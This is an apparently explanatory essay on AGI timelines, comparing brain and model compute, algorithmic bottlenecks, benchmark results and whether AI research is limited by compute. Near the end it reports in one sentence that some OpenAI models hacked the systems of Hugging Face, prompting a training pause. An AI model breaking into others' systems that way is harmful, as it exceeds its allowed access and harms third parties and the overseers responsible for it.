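Epoch AI's Direct Approach keeps the second half of Cotra's method, the projections of spending, prices and algorithms, but estimates the compute requirement from the behaviour of language models. As compute grows, a model's loss falls towards a floor that no model can beat. The remaining gap determines how much text an ideal judge would need to tell the model's writing from a person's:

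tokens needed ≈ ln(odds the judge wants) ÷ gap per token

For odds of 100 to 1, the top of the fraction is 4.6, so with a gap of 0.01 per token the judge needs about 460 tokens, or roughly a page. If more compute shrinks the gap to 0.001, the judge needs 4,600 tokens, the length of a short scientific paper. If even an ideal judge couldn't tell a model's papers from a scientist's, the model could presumably do the work of writing them. The scaling law gives how much compute makes the gap that small.

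This method avoids guessing the brain's speed or the right horizon length, but it extends the scaling law far beyond the training runs used to fit it. The estimate may be too high, because a system could do excellent science without writing like a human scientist, or too low, because research involves experiments and other work that a finished paper doesn't record.

According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the default settings of Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* give a 70 percent chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median year of 2036. These results extrapolate past trends and don't represent the considered views of Epoch AI's staff. The median is 16 years earlier than Cotra's, but Epoch AI also used newer data on prices, spending and algorithms, so not basing the estimate on the brain may explain only part of the difference.

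## The argument that compute is sufficient and algorithms are missing

The researchers who defend the sufficiency claim, that companies already have enough compute for AGI, argue in four steps:

1. A human brain becomes generally intelligent on about 1e24 FLOP.
2. Companies have trained models with hundreds of times as much.
3. Those models still lack abilities that ordinary adults have.
4. The models must therefore fall short because of how training uses its compute, not because there is too little of it.

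The conclusion follows only if brains and models start from similar points, learn from similar material and do similar jobs. Critics doubt all three conditions, and some also doubt that the models of 2026 still lack much.

### Byrnes, Sutskever and LeCun

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, compares the genome to a program's source code and a human lifetime to a training run. On this analogy, evolution corresponds to the research that produces a learning algorithm, so evolution's 1e41 FLOP shouldn't be counted as training compute.

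In 2021 he applied this to Cotra's lifetime anchor. He assumed that the brain uses a learning algorithm fundamentally unlike deep neural networks, and that people could understand it but haven't found it yet. On that assumption, most of Cotra's reasons for multiplying the raw lifetime figure by 1,000 disappear. A machine with the brain's algorithm would need no more data than a brain does. He also argued that her comparison with other human artefacts counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith's figures already include the computation needed to do a neuron's work on a chip.

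Byrnes thinks the right multiplier is well below one. Suppose 30 neurons pass a signal around a loop to produce a steady rhythm. A programmer who understood the circuit would replace it with one line of code that calculates a sine wave, which takes far less arithmetic than simulating the neurons. He gave at least a 25 percent chance that training would cost under $10 million once someone knew the algorithm, though he was only exploring what his assumptions implied when he gave that estimate.

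By 2025 he was defending some of those assumptions. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he points out that the cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he takes it to be one fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The same brain design that evolved on the savannah later produced farming, computers and rockets, so the algorithm must be very general. It must also be simple enough to fit in a genome.

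Byrnes expects that human-level AI will need about one gaming card to train and run, and a thousandth of the training compute of a 2022 language model. Google's PaLM took 2.5e24 FLOP, so a thousandth would be 2.5e21, which an RTX 4090 at full speed would perform in just under a year. This compute estimate is 400 times lower than the raw lifetime figure, and it rests on Byrnes's own opinions about what the brain computes. He also gives no argument for the claim that matters most here, that language models will never reach AGI. He states it as a belief and expects events to settle it soon.

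Training could also be slow even if compute were plentiful. A machine that needed 30 years of experience in strict order would take three years at ten times human speed. Developers might be able to shorten this by merging what several copies had learned, such as one that read about trucks and another that watched a baking programme. Present methods routinely do this, because each training step averages over many examples. But some lessons have to come before others, and Byrnes doesn't know how much of a childhood's learning could happen in parallel.

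Ilya Sutskever makes a less specific case. He co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and then founded Safe Superintelligence. In *Ilya Sutskever*, he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. Scaling was a safe investment for companies because more data and compute reliably improved their models. But the supply of text is finite, and he doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would now transform what models can do. So he expects another age of research, "just with big computers".

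Sutskever is most troubled that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He describes a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He compares today's models to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after practising for 10,000 hours. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career.

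Sutskever suggests value functions as a partial remedy. In current reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before a grader scores its answer, and it learns nothing until then. A value function estimates along the way whether the model is doing well, as a chess player knows at once that losing a piece was bad. He thinks a value function would save compute, but that training could achieve the same results more slowly without one. He has ideas about the deeper problem but declined to share them, so outsiders cannot assess them. He has a commercial interest in the view that ideas now matter more than scale, since his company has far less money than OpenAI.

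Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He objects to the training data as much as the algorithm. He has long argued that text leaves out most of what people learn by seeing and acting, and that machines should learn to predict how the physical world behaves. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander notes that LeCun still thinks the first AGI may use deep learning, while another critic, Gary Marcus, expects a combination of deep learning and something else.

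### How many words a learner needs

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites studies finding that children process grammar much as adults do by age five, when they have heard about 50 million words, or about 65 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, 240,000 times as many. Estimates of everything an adult has heard and read range from one billion to several billion tokens, which is still thousands of times less than the model's training data.

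The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from an amount of text closer to what a child encounters. Entrants may train on up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. In 2026 the organisers added a category for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

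One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 0.50. Bazin and colleagues collected these results:

| Learner | What it learns to predict | Words of text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | The next word | 100 million | 0.75 |
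| MiniBERTa | Hidden words | 10 million | 0.73 |
| ELC-BERT | Hidden words | 10 million | 0.80 |
| GPT-BERT | Both | 10 million | 0.81 |
| GPT-BERT | Both | 100 million | 0.86 |
| Individual adults | | | about 0.90 |
| Adults' combined judgments | | | 0.96 |

The human scores come from 20 paid volunteers who judged 335 pairs each.

These models are surprisingly close to people on ordinary grammar, and the method matters a lot. ELC-BERT does better with 10 million words than the GPT-2 design does with 100 million. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the rules in ELC-BERT's year let entrants repeat the same text as often as they liked. A third of GPT-BERT's training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model, so some of what it learned came indirectly from far more text than any child hears.

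Scores drop on the rarer constructions that linguists use to argue that children have inborn knowledge of grammar. A model with the GPT-2 design, trained on 10 million words, scored 0.65 on a test of these. It hardly beat chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. Bazin and colleagues also found that training on text resembling what children hear made no consistent difference, which they take as a sign that the models learn differently from children. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia.

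The 2025 BabyLM Challenge limited training to 100 million words in the small category and one billion in the others, counting every repeat (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). More passes through the text had improved scores the year before, but children don't hear the same conversation hundreds of times.

Many entrants presented the text from easiest to hardest, which hasn't led to consistent gains. The most effective entries changed the network's design or the training task. One winner hid words more often if the model found them hard to predict. In a new category, models could also learn from the feedback of a larger "teacher" model, but these models generally scored lower than those that learned from text alone.

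The BabyLM results are evidence that better methods can extract more from the same text, but they don't test whether a lifetime's compute is enough. The organisers' 120-million-parameter model processed about 1.6 billion tokens, including repeats, using roughly 1.2e18 FLOP. On Cotra's central estimate, a five-year-old's brain has performed about 1.6e23 FLOP, more than 100,000 times as much.

A closer test would be to train a network of 1e14 parameters, about the low estimate for the brain's synapses, on 3 billion tokens. By the parameter formula, one pass takes 1.8e24 FLOP, or about $1 million to $2.5 million of chip time at late-2026 prices if the chips ran efficiently. The parameters alone would fill the memory of 2,500 H100s, which a large company could easily afford. But with over 30,000 parameters per token, the network could memorise its text, and known methods would probably not teach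 it much more than that.

*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the BabyLM rules limit words and repeats but not FLOP. The contest is therefore a convenient test for methods that use more computation on each word, such as recursive Transformers, which pass their input through the same layers several times. So far, extra compute has not guaranteed success. Charpentier and colleagues found that training FLOP and performance did not fully correlate.

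They also cite a finding that may explain part of the gap between models and children. Large language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, but the internal circuits that make this possible form only after a model has been trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 40 to 80 times what a five-year-old has heard. So part of the training data may go towards making the model a quick learner, which a newborn may already be.

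### What evolution may have supplied

If babies inherit much of their intelligence, 1e24 FLOP undercounts the compute needed to produce it. But the genome holds only 750 megabytes, which have to describe the whole body. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, over 1,000 times as much, so a baby can't inherit anything like the contents of a trained language model.

A brain could inherit a very good way of learning, which takes little space in the genome. Sutskever thinks emotions may be part of this. He told Patel about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and could still solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever reads this as a hint that evolution built in a simple value function that guides everything else a person learns. The story illustrates his idea but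 is weak evidence for it, since it is a single case recalled from memory.

The genome's small size is also weak evidence of how hard its contents were to find. A proof of a famous theorem may fit on a few pages and still take mathematicians a century. Byrnes uses the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem with a long-standing $1 million prize, to explain why a fairly simple algorithm for intelligence could remain undiscovered. The example is also a reason to worry about how much compute the search would take. Evolution may have used up to 1e41 FLOP to find a genome that takes up less storage than many computer games, and nobody knows how much of that computation researchers can skip.

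Sutskever proposes separating inherited skill from general learning ability by comparing old skills with recent ones. People are good at seeing and moving, but their ancestors needed those skills for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution may have supplied most of the ability. This weakens LeCun's favourite comparison, that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, because teenagers start with excellent vision. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, yet people learn them quickly and reliably, which suggests to Sutskever that people have a better general learning method.

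This argument seems good, but it isn't conclusive. Mathematics may draw on older abilities, such as reasoning about space or following the rules of a language. Pupils also learn it from courses that teachers have improved over centuries.

Byrnes and Jacob Cannell, another writer on brains and AI, draw opposite conclusions from how recently the human and chimpanzee lines separated. Byrnes sees evidence that the algorithm is simple, while Cannell sees evidence for scale, since evolution had time to enlarge the brain and lengthen childhood but not to redesign the brain. Both could be right if an older algorithm that all primates share becomes generally intelligent only when it gets enough compute. Today's AI would then have enough compute but lack the algorithm.

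The argument also fails if Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed is far too low, and Sutskever himself mentions that neurons might do more computation than people think.

### Experience that isn't text

Children look like extremely efficient learners if we count only words and ignore what they see. By a rough estimate, the eyes send the brain 1e7 bits per second, so a 30-year-old has received around 1e16 bits. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or 1.6e14 bits at ten bits per token. By this measure, the 30-year-old has received about 60 times as much data as the model, and a five-year-old ten times as much.

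Most of the visual data a child receives is repetitive, since one moment looks much like the next. Sutskever notes that five-year-olds have spent most of their lives at home, yet he thinks that at that age he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. People who are blind from birth receive far less data and still learn to speak and reason like everyone else. The amount of visual data therefore can't explain why children are good at language.

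A child's actions may matter more. Children can test a guess by dropping a cup or asking a question, while a language model in pre-training processes whatever text comes next. Carers also point at things as they name them. The BabyLM organisers have included a category for models trained on captioned pictures as well as text, but in 2024 no entry in it beat their baselines, and such models remain difficult to train. Captioned pictures are a poor substitute for a child's experience, so this result is weak evidence about LeCun's idea of learning from the physical world.

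If the missing ingredient is experience, the first three steps of the argument could all be true and the conclusion about algorithms still wrong. Developers might have a good enough method but be training it on the wrong data. In practice, missing experience and missing algorithms are hard to separate, because nobody has a method that learns well from raw video and action, and finding one is largely an algorithmic problem.

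### Models learn different things

A leading model can discuss law, medicine and chemistry in dozens of languages, which no person can do. Its training compute produced that knowledge as well as any general intelligence it has, so it is misleading to say that a model gets less than a brain does from 500 times the compute. If 99.8 percent of the compute went into knowledge that no single person has, the remaining roughly 1e24 FLOP would match the estimate for a brain.

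Nobody knows the real share. But if breadth were the whole explanation, a model trained on much less text should cover fewer subjects and be just as capable within them. The BabyLM models don't fit this, because they were trained on about as much language as a child encounters and still can't form questions reliably. They were also trained with very little compute, so a larger model trained on narrow data might do better.

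Sutskever says a 15-year-old knows far less than a model but knows it more deeply, and wouldn't make the same mistakes. He thinks the term AGI has misled people. If general intelligence means being able to do nearly every job, humans don't have it either, since each person lacks most of the necessary knowledge and learns on the job. He would aim instead for something like a brilliant teenager who could learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

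Current language models can't keep learning from experience as people can. Developers fix a model's parameters before releasing it, and what it learns during a conversation is lost afterwards unless other software saves it as notes. Continual learning, which is learning that continues after release, would also let many copies of a model learn different jobs and pool what they learned.

Continual learning is only useful if each lesson takes few examples. If an employee needs to see a task five to ten times, a machine that learned 100 times more slowly would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations, which few managers would tolerate. A company that let its own copy learn for months would also have to start again when the next model came out, and developers now replace their models every few months. The lack of continual learning in today's products is therefore weaker evidence of a missing algorithm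 than it seems.

### What the models of 2026 can do

Byrnes says AI can't write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. Most people can't either, but some do. His more ordinary example is that a person controlling an unfamiliar robot gets much better within a few hours, without anyone having to run a research project first.

ARC-AGI-3 tests this second kind of ability. It puts a player into unfamiliar game-like worlds without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5 percent, which seemed to be strong evidence that the models lacked this ability. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July. On 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 percent in one setup and 99.9 percent in another.

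The two setups used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. The foundation's standard harness is the same for all developers' models, so 62.7 percent is the figure to compare with earlier scores. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working context. Both scores therefore measure the model and harness together. The 37-point difference came from handling information better during the test, with no further training. This modestly supports the view that better methods can replace compute, but the method here was an engineering improvement rather than a new theory of learning.

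The jump from 0.5 percent to 62.7 percent in six months weakens the argument that the March score proved language models can't learn new tasks. But it doesn't show that scale solved the problem, because there is no reliable estimate of Astra's training compute. OpenAI may also have trained the model on similar puzzles, in which case the higher score overstates how well it would handle unfamiliar tasks.

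METR's measurements show another gap shrinking. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a later correction to METR's method lowers recent values by up to 20 percent. The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short.

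Sixteen hours is two working days, and founding a large company takes years. If five years of one person's work is about 10,000 hours, the horizon would have to double a little over nine times to reach it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months, so at that rate the horizon would reach 10,000 hours in about three years. But METR's tasks are mostly software problems with a clear measure of success, whereas a founder has to decide what to work on and finds out only much later whether the decision was right. The horizon is also measured at a 50 percent success rate, which is too low for work such as running a company's payroll.

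People who agree about these results still disagree about whether Astra is AGI. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, while the ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Gary Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI, according to *AGI has arrived* (2026) in the Spanish newspaper Expansión. The test scores can't settle the matter by Sutskever's standard, which is whether the system could go on to learn a job it had never done. Under the looser standard of doing most well-defined computer work, the dispute is mainly about reliability.

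Models still lack abilities people have, but this has become a weaker premise. In March 2026, supporters of the argument could point to puzzles that any adult could solve and no model could. By September, they had to rely more on long projects and learning on the job, which are much harder to measure.

### The case for more scaling

The opposing view is that researchers already have the essential method. *Scaling hypothesis*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, describes this view as the theory that intelligence is "just" simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a very large scale. If so, a model that seems to lack an ability usually needs a larger training run.

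Cannell gave this view a numerical form in 2022. He proposed that, for networks with a good enough design, general capability is proportional to the total compute a system has used in learning, whether the system is a brain or a machine. He compared 17 examples, including:

| Brain | Lifetime compute | Artificial network | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honey bee | 1e17 | AlexNet, recognises images | 5e17 |
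| Cat | 2e21 | AlphaGo, plays Go | 5e20 |
| Raven | 2e22 | VPT, plays Minecraft | 5e22 |
| Language areas of the human brain | 1e24 | GPT-3 | 3e23 |
| Whole human brain | 1e25 | None in 2022 | |

His human figure is ten times Cotra's raw lifetime figure because he allows for the brain's sparse connections. He also lists an exception, the mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. From 2018 to 2022, miners performed the equivalent of about 5e28 FLOP, 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4, but produced no intelligence. In his model, compute sets a limit on capability, and a system reaches that limit only if it uses the compute for learning.

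Cannell describes the history of AI as a series of abilities that people once thought special. Machines succeeded at chess in the 1990s through brute-force search, at image recognition in 2012 through larger neural networks, then at Go, and then at language. Each time, critics moved on to the next ability. He concluded that machines would match people between 2026 and 2032 and put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 75 percent.

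Cannell's comparisons are loose, since nobody can say whether a program that plays Minecraft is more intelligent than a cat. His model also fits recent results poorly, because Grok 4 was trained with 50 times the compute he estimated for a human brain and still isn't AGI. He partly allowed for this. He thought AGI might need new algorithms as well as scale, and he expected compute to stop being the main constraint only when projects had several powers of ten more than a brain. Grok 4 had 1.7 powers of ten more. But the further companies go past the human figure without reaching AGI, the stronger the case, under his own model, that algorithms are the bottleneck.

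The pattern of vanishing gaps is better evidence for present methods than the animal comparisons are. It also has a weakness, because what people now call "scaling" includes many new methods. AlexNet, the Transformer and reasoning models all combined new methods with larger training runs. Someone who thinks algorithms are missing can reply that each gap closed when researchers found the next missing algorithm.

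Sceptics can also use Cotra's efficient-markets argument to object that if an undiscovered method were so valuable, someone should have found it by now. Byrnes replies that people sometimes miss valuable ideas for a long time, as they did with wheels on suitcases, but he admits that such cases are rare among technologies with huge profits at stake. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and none has yet led to a system of practical use. This shows that the problem is hard, but it is weak evidence about whether the answer is simple.

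Scott Alexander argues that even people who believe in a missing method should not expect AGI to be far off. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something is likely to last about as long again as it has already lasted. If *t* years have passed since the last big advance, a simple version of the rule gives

chance of another within *x* years = x ÷ (t + x)

The Transformer appeared nine years before his essay, so the chance of an equally important invention within three years is 3 ÷ 12, or 25 percent. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 percent in about five years.

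The calculation is a useful reply to the claim that AGI must be decades away if it requires a new paradigm. It is a weak forecast, though, because it relies on a single interval and on the choice of which inventions to count. If reasoning models count as a paradigm, the last one arrived in 2024 and the next is due much sooner. The rule also estimates the chance of some important invention, which might not be the one that AGI requires. Alexander considers the objection that later ideas are harder to find, and answers that the number of researchers also grows.

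He also doubts that a new method would change the trend much. In his account, new paradigms have mattered because they let scaling continue after an old method stopped improving with more compute. Language models still improve with more compute, so companies have little reason to risk replacing them. If progress stalled, he thinks companies would spend a few months trying the alternatives they already had, and progress would then resume where it left off, at the same rate.

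This assumes that one of those alternatives works and needs a similar amount of compute. Byrnes expects a method that needs so much less that the trend for language models would be irrelevant to it. He guesses that going from its first impressive results to a system that outperforms people at nearly everything would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. If such a method needed 1e24 FLOP or less and ran efficiently on existing chips, a data centre the size of Colossus 2 could complete a thousand training runs in under three weeks.

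## Whether finding better algorithms itself takes compute

AI laboratories search for better learning methods mostly by trial and error. A researcher trains a small model with a new idea, compares it with the old method, and tries again at a larger size if the result looks good. These experiments run on the same kinds of chips that laboratories use for final training runs and for serving customers. Algorithms and compute may therefore not be separate bottlenecks, because a laboratory could be short of good algorithms partly because it is short of chips. The extent of this depends on how well good researchers can make up for missing hardware.

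### Where the chips go

Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on compute for serving users. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, unreleased models and "derisking" runs, which rehearse a big run at a smaller size. The split is approximate because the press reports relied on investor documents that included projections for the last quarter. But even if the final runs cost twice Epoch AI's estimate, they took only a fifth of the $5 billion.

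Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern, although each had a research budget less than a twentieth of OpenAI's. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the accounts that the companies published before going public with the estimated cost of training their released models. Final runs took 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. Measured in FLOP, the shares would probably be somewhat higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, such as when jobs fail or researchers look for bugs.

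Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, since they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax fits that expectation, and Anthropic has accused it of distilling Claude by collecting more than 13 million exchanges with the model. Z.ai doesn't fit, and three companies are too few to draw a conclusion.

Laboratories' fleets have since grown a great deal. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 how much compute the five largest developers had at the end of 2025 for all purposes, in H100 equivalents:

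| Developer | Central estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how those companies divide their chips between their AI labs and other work, such as choosing which ads to show. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, while Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training.

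Half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied in 12 days the chip-hours used to train Grok 4. OpenAI could therefore do one enormous training run after another. If it still divides its research budget as it did in 2024, it chooses instead to spend most of it on trials, which suggests that its managers think finding better methods takes a lot of compute. They could be wrong, and some of the spending goes on producing data rather than searching for algorithms.

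### Substitutes and complements

In economic terms, researchers and compute may be substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can speed up its research by adding people to choose and design experiments more carefully. If they are complements, adding people helps little because they mostly wait for chips.

The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute. With an elasticity of 2, the company uses four times as much compute per researcher (2 squared). With an elasticity of 0.5, it uses only 1.4 times as much. With an elasticity of zero, it doesn't change the mix at all, like a haulage firm that needs one driver per lorry whatever drivers cost. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are called substitutes,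 and those below 1 are called complements.

The standard formula for combining the two inputs is

research effort = (½ × compute^r + ½ × labour^r)^(1/r), where r = (elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity

The halves mean that both inputs matter equally at the start. If compute stays at 1 and labour grows from 1 to 10, 100 or 1,000, research effort grows as follows:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
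|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |
| 1 (the formula becomes a simple product) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With an elasticity of 0.5 and a fixed supply of chips, no amount of labour can more than double research effort. Algorithms would still improve, but no faster than twice the original effort allows.

No company can hire a thousand times as many researchers, but AI systems might one day supply that much labour. The elasticity has therefore become important in the debate about a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Even if labour could substitute for compute, research effort would also have to grow fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out.

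### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity. They collected headcounts, wages, training compute and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and compute per employee rose by an even larger factor. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that compute and researchers are good substitutes.

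That calculation treats a FLOP as equally useful for research in every year. But if experiments have to resemble the newest models to be very informative, they need more FLOP as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation with the number of near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute, dividing each company's research compute by its training compute to get that number. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, because training runs grew faster than chips became cheaper. The companies still spent a rising share of their money on compute, as buyers do when they can't easily substitute something else. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

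OpenAI's 2024 budget shows why the choice matters. The $4.5 billion that didn't go into final runs would have paid for all of that year's final runs nine times over. That is very few experiments if researchers learn only from full-size runs, but 9,000 if they can predict the outcome from runs a thousandth of the size. Whitfill and Wu allow for such predictions, but their conclusion doesn't change if the size of experiments relative to full runs stays fixed. Experiments would have to keep getting smaller relative to full runs, perhaps because AI systems became better than people at predicting large runs from small ones. More efficient training doesn't change the conclusion either, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and final runs by the same proportion.

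Neither elasticity is reliable. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The lower estimate is supposed to be about the number of near-frontier experiments, but this assumption fixes that number in advance. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed. The higher estimate falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, just low enough to imply complements, when chip prices are calculated differently.

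*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive. It proposes that laboratories give research teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare the results. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. No laboratory has published such an experiment or survey. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a theoretical paper of October 2026, leaves experimental compute out of its model but concedes that a lack of such compute could limit progress.

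### What past inventions took

Research papers offer more direct evidence, because many report which models the researchers trained and on what hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper.

Many of the 36 innovations took very little compute to develop. The paper that introduced the Transformer reports experiments totalling about 4e19 FLOP, all on one machine with eight chips. That much computation costs between $24 and $56 at late-2026 prices. AdamW took about 2e19 FLOP and RMSNorm about 1.4e20. Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation, often because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model. Some of these nine need many chips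 for a short time. The developers of ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training data structures across many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a strict limit on compute. Capping total operations at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half of them, and so would capping hardware at eight H100s. He concludes that such limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. For the same reason, he doubts that American export controls on chips will slow algorithmic research in rival countries much.

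The experiments are getting bigger, though. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the total used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would be around 1e24 FLOP by 2028, the same as the raw estimate of a human brain's lifetime computation. Researchers with more chips tend to use them, so part of the increase may not have been necessary. The largest training runs have grown even faster, so published experiments have been shrinking relative to the models they are meant to improve. This is evidence against the view that experiments must be close in size to the largest training runs to be useful.

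Barnett's figures leave out much of the compute that research uses. They cover successful ideas, but a laboratory also uses compute to test ideas that fail. If only one idea in a hundred works, finding it might take a hundred times the published amount. The figures also leave out most later tests at larger sizes, the earlier work on which each paper built, and everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret. Post-training is missing too, including the methods behind reasoning models. On the other hand, if the researchers had been short of compute, they could probably have managed with less than they used.

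DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that did well with fewer chips. The $6 million it reported for training V3 corresponds to about 3 million chip-hours, roughly an eightieth of what Grok 4 took. This total excludes DeepSeek's own experiments. Barnett catalogued 17 innovations for V3 and credits DeepSeek with 5 of them, though he cautions that developers tend to cite their own work. The rest came from elsewhere, and other companies had already shown that models of that quality were possible. DeepSeek's success is good evidence that a strong team can refine known methods on modest hardware, but weaker evidence that it can find a method nobody has made work yet.

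### Methods that pay off only in large runs

Some of the most valuable inventions, including the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, save a larger proportion of compute in larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula to show what this could mean for research on fixed hardware:

capability = (the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute) × training compute

If algorithm quality and compute both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Raising only algorithm quality to 1,000 leaves capability at 10,000, because a training run with 100 units of compute is too small to use the better algorithms. Raising compute to 1,000 as well takes capability to a million. Under these assumptions, even brilliant researchers soon stop making progress without new chips, and someone who saw only that progress had stopped might easily conclude that algorithms were the bottleneck.

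Real methods are less extreme, and their benefits sometimes show up in small runs. Gundlach and colleagues could see the Transformer pulling ahead of the LSTM in runs that each cost at most a few cents of chip time. The Chinchilla rule, by contrast, makes hardly any difference at 1e20 FLOP, so someone limited to runs of that size would have had little reason to switch to it.

Extrapolating a trend from small training runs over many powers of ten is risky. A company about to spend half a billion dollars on a training run will want to test a new method at several sizes in between, and those tests take compute. The evidence suggests that finding a new idea often takes little compute, but that gaining enough confidence to use it in a large run takes much more.

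Finding better algorithms may also require less compute than past research suggests. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. Many university researchers already look for methods that work well in small runs. Developers would have more reason to do the same if compute stopped growing, though nobody knows how much they would find.

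The question may start to matter in practice within a few years. The five largest developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had perhaps a fifth between them, and they have been adding capacity faster than the world as a whole. If they kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent in five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production. If finding better algorithms requires large experiments, algorithmic progress would then slow along with the growth of training runs. Safety pauses also held back training in 2026. For example, Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*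 mentions that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

### AI systems as researchers

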